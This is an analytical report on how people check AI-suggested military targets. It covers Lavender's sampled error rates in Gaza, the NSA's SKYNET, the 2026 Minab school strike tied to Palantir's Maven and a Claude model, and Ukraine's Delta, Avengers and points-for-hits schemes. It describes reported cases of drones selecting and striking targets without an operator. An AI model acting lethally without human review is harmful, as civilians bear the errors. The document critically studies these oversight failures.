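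Even a sound estimate applies only to the list that staff sampled. When the military lowered the threshold to get more targets, as B. said it did, the added names resembled known militants less closely, so a larger share of them was presumably wrong. If the original threshold gave 20,000 names, 10 per cent of them wrong, and a lower one added 17,000 names, 30 per cent of them wrong, the error rate for the whole list would rise to 19 per cent. Officers who remembered the sample would still think it was 10 per cent.

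Conditions in Gaza were also changing quickly. On 13 October 2023, about a week before the reported check, Israel told more than a million people in the north to leave within 24 hours. Human Rights Watch notes that people in an emergency often change numbers or devices, so a phone is a poor stand-in for a person. One source said that officers began tracking everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, when the sample was already out of date. If staff had checked only affiliation, they could have counted a militant's name as correct even though his brother now had his phone, and the bomb would then have hit the brother's house.

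The overall error rate can also be low even when the software is nearly always wrong about one group. If Lavender had wrongly marked 100 workers from one civil defence service, a random sample of 300 from 37,000 names would have a 44 per cent chance of including none of them. If one or two appeared, staff would count them as part of the expected 10 per cent error rate and might not notice that they had the same employer. Statisticians deal with this by drawing a separate sample from each group, but they first have to suspect which groups matter.

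### Bolts and people

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests part of a batch to decide whether to take all of it. Suppose a buyer receives 37,000 bolts and can tolerate 1 per cent being defective. The buyer and supplier agree that the buyer will test 300 bolts, expecting about three to fail, and accept the batch if no more than seven do. If 30 fail, the buyer returns the whole batch, or the supplier tests every bolt and replaces the bad ones. Armies inspect ammunition in much the same way, because test-firing a shell uses it up.

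The reported check on Lavender resembles this, but it lacks much of what makes the method reasonable for bolts. +972's sources do not mention a pass mark set in advance, so commanders may have decided that 90 per cent was enough only after seeing the result. The sources also do not describe what would have happened if the list had failed. Inspectors often respond to a rejected batch of bolts by checking every one. In Gaza that would have meant investigating each name, which commanders wanted to avoid.

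The buyer of a bad bolt can also replace it. When the military acted on a wrong name, nobody could undo the harm to the man and whoever was at home with him. Factories also test again after they change a machine's settings. Lowering Lavender's threshold was that kind of change, but no source describes a second sample.

The officer who defended the lack of checks on junior militants argued that an army has to accept the software's margin of error. A commander can estimate that margin from a sample, but whether to accept it is a moral and legal judgment that the commander would have to make even if the estimate were perfect.

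### SKYNET's false alarms

A low false alarm rate does not guarantee an accurate list when real targets are rare. For example, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. NSA analysts trained a program on the phones of six of seven known couriers, tested whether it could pick out the seventh courier's phone from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and repeated the test, leaving out a different courier each time. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. After the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

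At those rates, the program would have wrongly flagged 99,000 (0.18 per cent) or 4,400 (0.008 per cent) of the 55 million phones that the NSA had scored. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, also give 99,000, but their lower figure is 15,000 because they multiplied the rate by Pakistan's whole population instead of the number of phones scored. Nobody knows how many real couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the program would have found 500 of them and wrongly flagged 4,400 other people at the lower rate, so about 90 per cent of its list would have been wrong. At the higher rate, more than 99 per cent would have been wrong.

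If the NSA had thoroughly investigated a random sample of 300 phones from the finished list, it would have found that about 270 did not belong to couriers. Such a sample measures the list error rate directly, however rare couriers are in the population. The reported check on Lavender was well designed in this respect, because staff sampled the names that the program had selected.

The NSA's test also depended on very few cases. If a program finds four of seven couriers, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. A false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent among 100,000 phones is eight phones, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Grothoff and Porup add that the seven couriers came from one known group, which may have made the missing one unusually easy to find.

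To judge the results for all 55 million phones, the analysts counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency was already targeting for surveillance. They found 21, and chance alone would have given less than one, so the program did much better than guesswork. But the analysts were comparing its choices with the agency's earlier suspicions, and the other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to truck drivers.

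Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom a slide lists as a member of al-Qaeda. This result, which Grothoff and Porup call bizarre, makes more sense if the aim was to find people who behave like couriers, since a journalist who interviews militant leaders has to travel to them. The phone might have been a useful lead to those leaders, but its movements were poor evidence that Zaidan was a member of al-Qaeda. A checker could have marked the result as right or wrong depending on the question, as with a civil defence worker in Gaza.

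George Danezis, a security researcher, told Grothoff and Porup that the same program would make fewer mistakes in a group where the people it was meant to find were more common, such as people one or two contacts away from a known suspect. If 100 of 10,000 such phones belonged to couriers, the program would correctly flag 50 couriers and, at a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, wrongly flag 18 other people. But the rate might be higher in such a group, because the relatives and drivers of militants probably resemble couriers more than the average Pakistani does.

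No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output led directly to strikes. The slides call the results preliminary, and an agency that finds a courier would often prefer to follow him to his superiors. Despite their title, Grothoff and Porup acknowledge that they do not know what happened to the people the program flagged or whether analysts reviewed each profile. Zaidan later sued the US government over an alleged kill list, but a federal judge dismissed his claim because the link between SKYNET and such a list was speculative.

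### Measuring errors and removing them

The best argument for sampling is that it measures how often the whole system is wrong, which reviewing targets one at a time seldom does. An officer who approves 50 names a day leaves a record of 50 approvals, but not of how many were mistakes. A sample is also small enough to investigate properly. At five hours a name, 300 names take 1,500 hours, or about six shifts each for 30 qualified analysts.

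Measuring errors also lets an army compare software with people. According to the NZ Herald, an audit of one Israeli language-processing program found it less accurate than a human officer would have been. That comparison is more useful to a commander than a 90 per cent accuracy figure alone, because analysts working by hand might do better or worse than 90 per cent. If the analysts had been wrong 15 per cent of the time, B. would have had good reason to trust Lavender more than them on any single name, but a much longer list could still have contained more mistakes in total.

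Checking one sample before a program goes into wide use isn't enough to replace checking each target. Sylvia (2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's targeting software. Without such assessments, commanders could not know whether an accuracy rate from October still held in December. Under a more useful scheme, checkers would review new samples every week and after each change of threshold, without seeing the program's scores and with evidence the program had not used. Commanders would also decide beforehand what error rate would make them stop using the list.

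The results could then guide individual review. Suppose analysts find 90 errors among 300 names with scores below 70, but only six among 300 names with scores above 90. The army could drop the low-scoring names or assign its few Arabic speakers to check them. If the errors were instead concentrated among high-scoring civil defence workers, reviewers would know to check those workers closely, which they could not have learned from the scores.

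Even without a legal duty to verify each target, someone would still have to examine the names in the better group. Six errors in 300 is 2 per cent, so if 10,000 people scored above 90, about 200 would be on the list by mistake, and the only way to remove them is to investigate everyone on it.

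## What did the 2026 Iran war show about review at speed?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States had built its target lists over decades. That morning a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A random sample of the list would probably have missed the school, so someone had to check that particular target to catch the error.

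The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. But Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military's own first reviews, finished within a week, indicated that an American strike had hit the school. Most of what is known about how commanders approved the target comes from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them about an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

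### What Maven did in the first days

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting them, down to fuel and munitions. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for it.

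The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role for Claude, citing earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti writes that language models were still a long way from making targeting decisions. Both could be describing the same process, in which Maven draws up a list partly from Claude's summaries and a person picks from it, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to tell.

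The figure of 1,000 is the number of suggestions, so the number of targets struck that day may differ. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that over 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. The monitoring group Airwars found that the attackers hit more sites in the opening days than in the first days of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including Gaza, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

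Reviewers had far more time to check a site like the one in Minab than the 20 seconds that B. described in Gaza, even though a thousand suggestions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Albergotti's sources say that the site would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose in advance. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers would then have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, though it is unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers therefore had years to check this site, and then another day or two before the strike.

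The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the official position that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide whether to strike. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, but the official position does not specify what those commanders, or the staff who prepared their lists, checked.

### How a school stayed on the list

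The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) adds that a playground and sports markings appeared years before the attack. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

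At least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, The Decoder reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

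Kaine (2026), a letter from a Democratic senator to the defense secretary, says officials kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target despite the analyst's concerns. The Decoder likewise reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The later reviews added little if they all started from the same record.

The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, but its age may not have been the main problem. If the report is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, three years after the fence and the separate entrance were visible from above. Later reviewers may not have looked at it closely, or may have already believed that it showed a naval facility. But Albergotti calls the changes subtle, and a new wall inside a military compound doesn't prove there is a school behind it.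 An internet search would have been more useful than a longer look at the imagery, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the office had been updating these lists until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, reports that Hegseth's cuts also reduced Central Command's team of ten civilian-harm specialists to one full-time employee. One person could hardly have examined thousands of targets, and a larger staff would have had a better chance of finding the school. But the cuts can't explain the original error. The school had been separate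 from the base since at least 2016, years before the cuts, and Congress did not direct the Pentagon to create the Center until 2022. Bryant also says that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The most serious allegation is that senior commanders approved targets based on outdated intelligence in the weeks around the start of the war. Three sources told CNN that the target databases had displayed warnings that intelligence on sites in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes the report. Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

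袁 (2026) summarizes the same investigation for the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, and adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Central Command declined to comment to CNN because the inquiry was still open.

Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. They started with moving targets and the sites that most directly threatened American forces, and left fixed facilities for later. This order makes sense for keeping records current, because a missile launcher, unlike a naval base, may move overnight. But it is safe only if the commander also waits to attack the sites that analysts have not yet checked. A site in Minab that was too low a priority to check before the war was among the targets on the first day.

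A commander might answer that the opening hours of a war are valuable because the enemy has not yet moved its people and equipment out of its bases. That is a real military reason to hit a fixed site early, but also a reason to check the site before choosing the date. The United States and Israel decided when to begin, so the timetable did not depend on Iran's first missile launch.

The size of the backlog is not public, so any estimate of the time needed to clear it is only illustrative. If 3,000 records needed re-vetting and each took two hours, 100 analysts working 12-hour shifts would have finished in five days, and 20 analysts would have needed 25. The actual number of analysts may have been closer to 20. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism,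 and that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The warnings may have been easy to dismiss. A warning that appears on most of a country's records does little to help an officer identify the wrong ones. Suppose ten of the 3,000 stale records listed a civilian site as a target. An officer who ignored every warning would have been right 2,990 times but approved ten attacks on civilians. Somebody would have had to check all 3,000 records to find those ten.

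It is also unclear whether Central Command vetted the intelligence behind the target, a step that US doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for first-day strikes would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but the review could have been anything from new imagery and a search of public sources to a circular check against the database, as in the Belgrade embassy case.

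### The strike and its dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After the news reached Minab, teachers there started calling parents to collect their children. Just Security puts the attack on the school between about 10:00 and 10:45 and describes three strikes. It says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved pupils. The Associated Press found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound but could not verify how many hit the school.

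Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and it has published no full list of the dead. Airwars spent months matching names to open sources and identified 157 people. They included 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. A United Nations mission also counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Senators gave a higher total in a July letter posted by the U.S. Senate (2026).

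| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab on the first day, as a resident told Associated Press | At least 108 | Not given |
| Airwars, in Associated Press | 157 named, up to 168 | 123 named |
| United Nations mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | Not given |
| Senators' letter, U.S. Senate | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
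| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The two versions of the state media figure probably reflect confusion over whether 168 counted only the children or all the dead. If it was the total, it matches the top of Airwars' range. The 157 names are the best-supported minimum. The doctors' count of 108 was early, and they warned that it was probably too low.

### What investigators learned and who was told

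President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired the missile. The evidence points to a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. US intelligence also suspected an Iranian missile at first but dropped the idea almost immediately, according to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days how the mistake happened".

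After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. They suspected damage control, because a 2025 assessment by the agency had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost the job.

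A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed an investigator from outside Central Command, and the official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the two could not run at the same time. The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is plausible, given how long the record had been wrong, but it does not explain the claim by Cohen's sources that Central Command restricted interviews with those involved to a handful of officers.

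Because of that restriction, the people checking targets for later strikes may never have seen the details of the mistake, though it came to light within days. By contrast, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described its operation in less than a month.

In October 2026, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the findings would stay unpublished until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg. By early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released them.

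### A machine, a database or a timetable?

In March, the people who spoke to Albergotti blamed human analysts. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than people can and might have noticed the new walls or found the school online. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also attributed the strike to a common human error.

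By September, the explanation included more factors. Chennamkulath, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human probably made the final decision.

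Bloomberg's sources were better placed than Albergotti's, who were former officials and people who knew parts of the campaign. Much of Albergotti's article describes what reviewers would normally have done. But the two accounts are compatible. An analyst could have failed to correct the record, Maven could have recommended the site because of that record, and a commander could have approved it.

The claim that AI would not have made this mistake assumes that someone would have given the software recent images and told it to look for discrepancies. Maven apparently did not run such a check for Minab. After the strike, engineers changed it so that it could reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that it had not been doing so adequately before.

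The strike would almost certainly not have taken place if the record had been correct, since military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the list. Without Maven, planners would still have had the wrong record and the same pressure for targets. They might have worked more slowly and not reached a low-priority building on the first day, leaving analysts time to update the record. But a large staff could also have prepared the attack by hand, since the site had been on file for years.

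More time alone might not have saved the school either, since reviewers had years before the war and still renewed the target. If commanders had obeyed the warnings and someone had checked the site against recent images or public listings, they would probably have found the school. If they had only compared the file with MIDB again, the target would have passed.

The wrong record therefore looks like the source of the error, and the timetable removed the last good chance to catch it. The evidence that commanders deferred to Maven is weaker, and some of it suggests they did not. They reportedly dismissed a machine's warning, which automation bias would not lead them to do. They may have accepted the output that gave them targets and, on the same day, ignored the output that would have delayed them. A demand for targets would explain that pattern, which neither general trust nor general distrust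 of computers would.

The unpublished findings could change this assessment. If officers skipped the re-vetting because they assumed Maven had already checked its data, misplaced trust in the software would explain why they ignored the warnings. What the approving officer saw on the screen also matters. CNN's sources say the warnings were in the target databases, but the published accounts do not make clear whether Maven displayed them beside its recommendations. The officer may have seen a warning and dismissed it, or may have seen only an entry for a naval base, which would be a different mistake.

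### Using more AI to check targets

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now flag anomalies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

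Including open-source material may be the most valuable change, because it can contradict the official record. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. This check would cost little and could have flagged the school in Minab, though it would work less well in places where few schools and clinics appear online.

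Whether the new flags save anyone depends on how officers respond to them. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and that the software flags four of those five along with a tenth of the correct targets. It raises about 104 flags, of which 100 are false alarms. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, 13 analysts could clear them in an eight-hour shift, which is far less work than investigating all 1,000 targets. But a commander in a hurry could start ignoring the flags because 96 per cent of them were false, as commanders reportedly did with the database warnings.

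The fifth civilian site has no flag, and reviewers may now take its absence as evidence that the site is safe to strike. Before the change, the site would at least have been one of 1,000 unchecked entries. The new software could therefore make such errors of omission more likely, even as it reduces total errors.

Maven also still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from one strike list, the old entry stays in MIDB until somebody changes it by hand, and another planner may find it in the next war. The 2019 analyst's discovery was lost in a similar way. A stricter system would block a strike on any flagged target until a named person had cleared it with evidence from outside the record, and would send the correction back to the database. It is unclear from the public descriptions of Central Command's changes whether an officer in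 a hurry can still click past the warning.

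## How do people check software-supplied targets in the Russia–Ukraine war?

In Ukraine, the people who approve an attack can often see the target on live video, whereas nobody preparing the strike on Minab seems to have looked closely at a recent picture of the school. Most targets in Ukraine are vehicles, weapons, drones or soldiers near the front, and crews film the hits. Reviewers therefore have much more information than a name and a score. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes figures on detections and hits, but not on how often people reject what the software has found.

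### From drone video to strike

Ukrainian forces share what they know through Delta, a digital map that combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) traces Delta to volunteers who were fighting Russian-backed separatists in 2014. At that time, drone sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before anyone could fire. Today Vezha, a part of Delta, carries live drone video, and an AI platform called Avengers searches that video for military equipment.

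Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes a typical case. Its author, James Andreasen, is a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with an American assistance group for Ukraine. An operator is watching 30 video feeds when Avengers detects a probable vehicle in one of them and an alert flashes beside that feed. Someone looks at the video and classifies the object as specifically as the picture allows, perhaps as a howitzer or just as a car or unknown, then publishes it to Delta with the coordinates, time, an image and a user name. The commander responsible for the area often already has authority to attack and can use any available weapon without asking a distant headquarters.

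Méheut and Konovalova describe a faster case in an underground command post on the eastern front. Coloured frames on the drone video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to distinguish in orange. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, which marked the spot on the map for every nearby unit to see, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units.

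In this account, nobody formally confirmed that the man was a lawful target. The drone crews launched once the duty officer had seen the frame and the video and logged him. The decision may have been reasonable, because the officer could see the man and had a map of Ukrainian positions. But it was one person's quick judgment, made after the software had already suggested that the man was a target.

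A battalion chief of staff told the two reporters that artillery used to take at least 20 minutes to fire after an enemy position was reported, and now takes three to five. Much of the time saved probably came from cutting out radio calls and retyping, so the faster process doesn't necessarily give people less time to look at the target.

Artillery crews can't see what is at the coordinates they receive, so they depend more on what other people have seen. Besides Delta, Ukrainian forces use GIS Arta and Kropyva, two programs that help pass targets to the guns. Kahn and colleagues group all three as systems that pool sensor data and offer recommendations, but they don't describe how crews check those recommendations. A gun crew's best safeguard is a drone crew that keeps watching until the gun fires and can report if the target has left or someone else has arrived.

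### Why live video helps

A reviewer can check an Avengers alert against the video that produced it, whereas no picture could have shown whether a man on Lavender's list was a fighter.

The pilot of an attack drone then gets a second look at the target, some minutes later and through another camera. If the first reviewer mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the pilot may notice on the way in. The pilot has new evidence, whereas the reviewers of the Belgrade embassy target compared one wrong record with another. But the pilot expects to see an armoured vehicle and may miss the error, as officers on the Vincennes did when they kept believing a wrong label even though correct data were available.

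Delta makes it easier to question a target. According to Andreasen, a strike crew can open the image a marker is based on and use secure chat to ask the people who reported it whether the vehicle is still moving. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record for one Russian howitzer, which listed when it was first seen and which units had attacked it. Such a history can expose a mistake, but later crews' additions can also make a wrong first label look well established.

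The workload is also different. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives a total of 200,218 confirmed hits for June 2026, or about 6,700 a day. Crews have to fly a drone to each of these targets. If 2,000 crews (an invented figure) shared the work, each would average three or four confirmed hits a day and spend much of its shift watching targets. In Gaza, B. could check dozens of names a day because other people planned and flew the attacks.

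Software is most useful here for searching, because Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, far more than people can watch attentively. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets*, the ministry has argued that automatic detection reduces mistakes from fatigue. This is plausible for someone with 30 feeds on a screen.

The software's accuracy is harder to judge. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, the software finds 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in Vezha's video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each item. The 70 per cent figure leaves out false alarms. Suppose the video shows 100 Russian vehicles, and the software marks 70 of them along with 30 civilian cars. It has found 70 per cent of the enemy's vehicles, but 30 per cent of its alerts are wrong, and the reviewers have to catch those.

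### What the camera misses

Both armies camouflage their equipment. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in an interview carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting therefore picks up less than half of targets. The ministry's figure of 70 per cent is compatible with this because it covers only equipment visible in the video. A missed tank is mainly a military problem, but a reviewer who gets used to looking inside the coloured frames may also overlook an unframed person standing next to a framed tank.

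A good decoy can fool both the software and the reviewer because they judge the same picture. Exposing it requires a different kind of evidence. Andreasen mentions that an electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst cannot. The same team might also notice that a supposed radar never transmits. Attacking a decoy usually wastes a drone and harms nobody, so this kind of error affects the army's supplies more than it affects civilians.

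Night also makes the reviewer's job harder, because a person who appears only as a warm shape gives the reviewer less to judge than a person in a visible uniform. In October 2025 Ukraine was still working on night detection for Avengers, according to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*. The ministry now offers developers some thermal images for training.

Radio Svoboda reported in October 2026 on AI that can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a box around it, even if the pilot can't see it. A pilot who approves such a box relies on the software alone, much as an officer does with an unexplained score. The pilot can check the target by flying closer and looking again, as long as the video link holds.

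The hardest cases are probably civilians who live or travel near the front. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that the "kill zone", where drones hunt for targets, is 18 to 24 miles wide. A strip that wide can include villages and roads. Live video may show a car clearly without showing who is in it, and a crew that believes all the civilians have left will tend to assume any moving figure is a soldier. Matviyuk says that, to protect civilians, an operator always commands the final strike. Protecting civilians is a sensible reason for the rule, but this statement doesn't show how often the rule works.

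### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Russian jamming can cut the link between a pilot and a drone just before it reaches the target. Ukrainian developers therefore use final guidance, in which a person selects the target and software steers the drone the rest of the way. benborges.xyz (2025) relays the German newspaper Bild's description of videos from one Ukrainian corps. In the videos, green boxes mark possible targets and purple boxes mark targets that the software has already recognised. The box turns red when the operator approves an attack with the cursor.

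*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of AI-guided drones that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Drones from six of the seven manufacturers did this in at least two of three attempts. The ministry reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, and it wants AI on every drone at the front.

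A person still chooses the target, but from further away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time a soldier may try to surrender, or the drone's target lock may shift from a truck to the house behind it. The pilot can turn the drone away unless jamming has cut the link, in which case nobody can intervene and the approval is based on what the pilot could see from 500 metres.

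According to Andreasen, many experienced pilots still prefer to fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way. They can also recognise when the software has locked onto the wrong thing. For these pilots, flying by hand is more effective and also keeps a person watching, which removes much of the usual conflict between speed and care. Andreasen expects the software to improve, and the conflict will probably return when it does.

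### Points for confirmed hits

Under Ukraine's ePoints scheme, units earn points for hits and exchange those points for drones and other equipment on a government marketplace. About 95 per cent of drone units take part, and the scheme delivered more than 181,000 items between the start of 2026 and late April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

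The Washington Post reports that at least two videos must support each claim. In one case, the attack drone's camera showed a Russian soldier throwing his hands above his head and starting to run before the picture cut out. A surveillance drone then filmed his body. Such videos are much better evidence than the paper totals of the Phoenix programme in Vietnam, where an official who was short of a quota could add a dead man's name.

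But the videos mainly confirm that a unit hit what it claims to have hit. The people who award points see the videos only after the attack, when they can no longer stop it. They also see only what units submit, and a crew that realised it had killed a farmer would have no reason to claim points, so the archive of successful claims can't show how often crews choose the wrong target. Delta now has a module that records drone missions generally, and inspectors could instead sample those records at random, including attacks for which nobody claimed points.

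The point values also influence what crews look for. In August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that the government doubled the reward for killing or wounding soldiers the next month. The current values are secret, but the minister in charge said in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points, according to The Washington Post. If a tank is still worth eight, a crew now earns more points for hitting one soldier than for destroying a tank.

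Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, explained that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending in small groups of infantry, so the rewards had to change too. That makes military sense, but it also steers crews towards targets that are harder to identify, because a lone figure in a field could be a civilian, while hardly any civilians drive tanks. Personnel still accounted for only 29 per cent of the engagement reports that Delta collected in the year to mid-2026 (almost 240,000 of 820,000).

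The points system does give units a strong reason to accept a surrender when they have some way of taking the prisoner, because a captured soldier earns ten times as many points as a dead one. But there is no sign that a crew earns points for looking closely at a marked target, deciding that it is a civilian car and leaving it alone.

### Does a person still decide?

The defence ministry and every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Matviyuk's interviewer say that a human operator makes the final decision on every target. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages, but that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*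 (2026) describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, which appears to conflict with the ministry's purchases of final-guidance modules.

In one reported exception, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that ten drones had hunted for targets near Chasiv Yar two years earlier with no link to an operator. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. The account rests on his word alone, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is accurate, somebody chose the area and time of the attack, but nobody checked the targets before the drones struck. Small Wars Journal points out that such an attack may leave no video or operator's log for investigators to examine.

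A statement from Mykhailo Fedorov carries more weight because he was defence minister until recently. In August 2026 he said that Ukraine was testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. In April, Kyrylo Budanov, who had long led Ukraine's military intelligence, called for a shift to systems that identify targets on their own and said Ukraine already had some, UNITED24 Media reported. These statements point to trials and plans, but Andreasen still found that drones that search, select and attack by themselves were uncommon at the front.

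Human involvement has shrunk furthest in air defence. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes an interceptor drone that carried out 95 per cent of an engagement automatically and needed only a single click from the operator. The target was a Shahed, a long-range attack drone with nobody on board, so a hasty approval is much less dangerous than it would be for a strike on a person on the ground.

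Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. He argued that an operator who disagrees with the software and turns out to be right gains nothing. Hoskins offered a scenario rather than data. His argument is weaker for a Ukrainian pilot who can see a truck clearly on the screen and so has good grounds for overruling a wrong label. It applies better to a pilot asked to approve a box around something barely visible, especially since points are awarded for hits.

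### What is known about Russia

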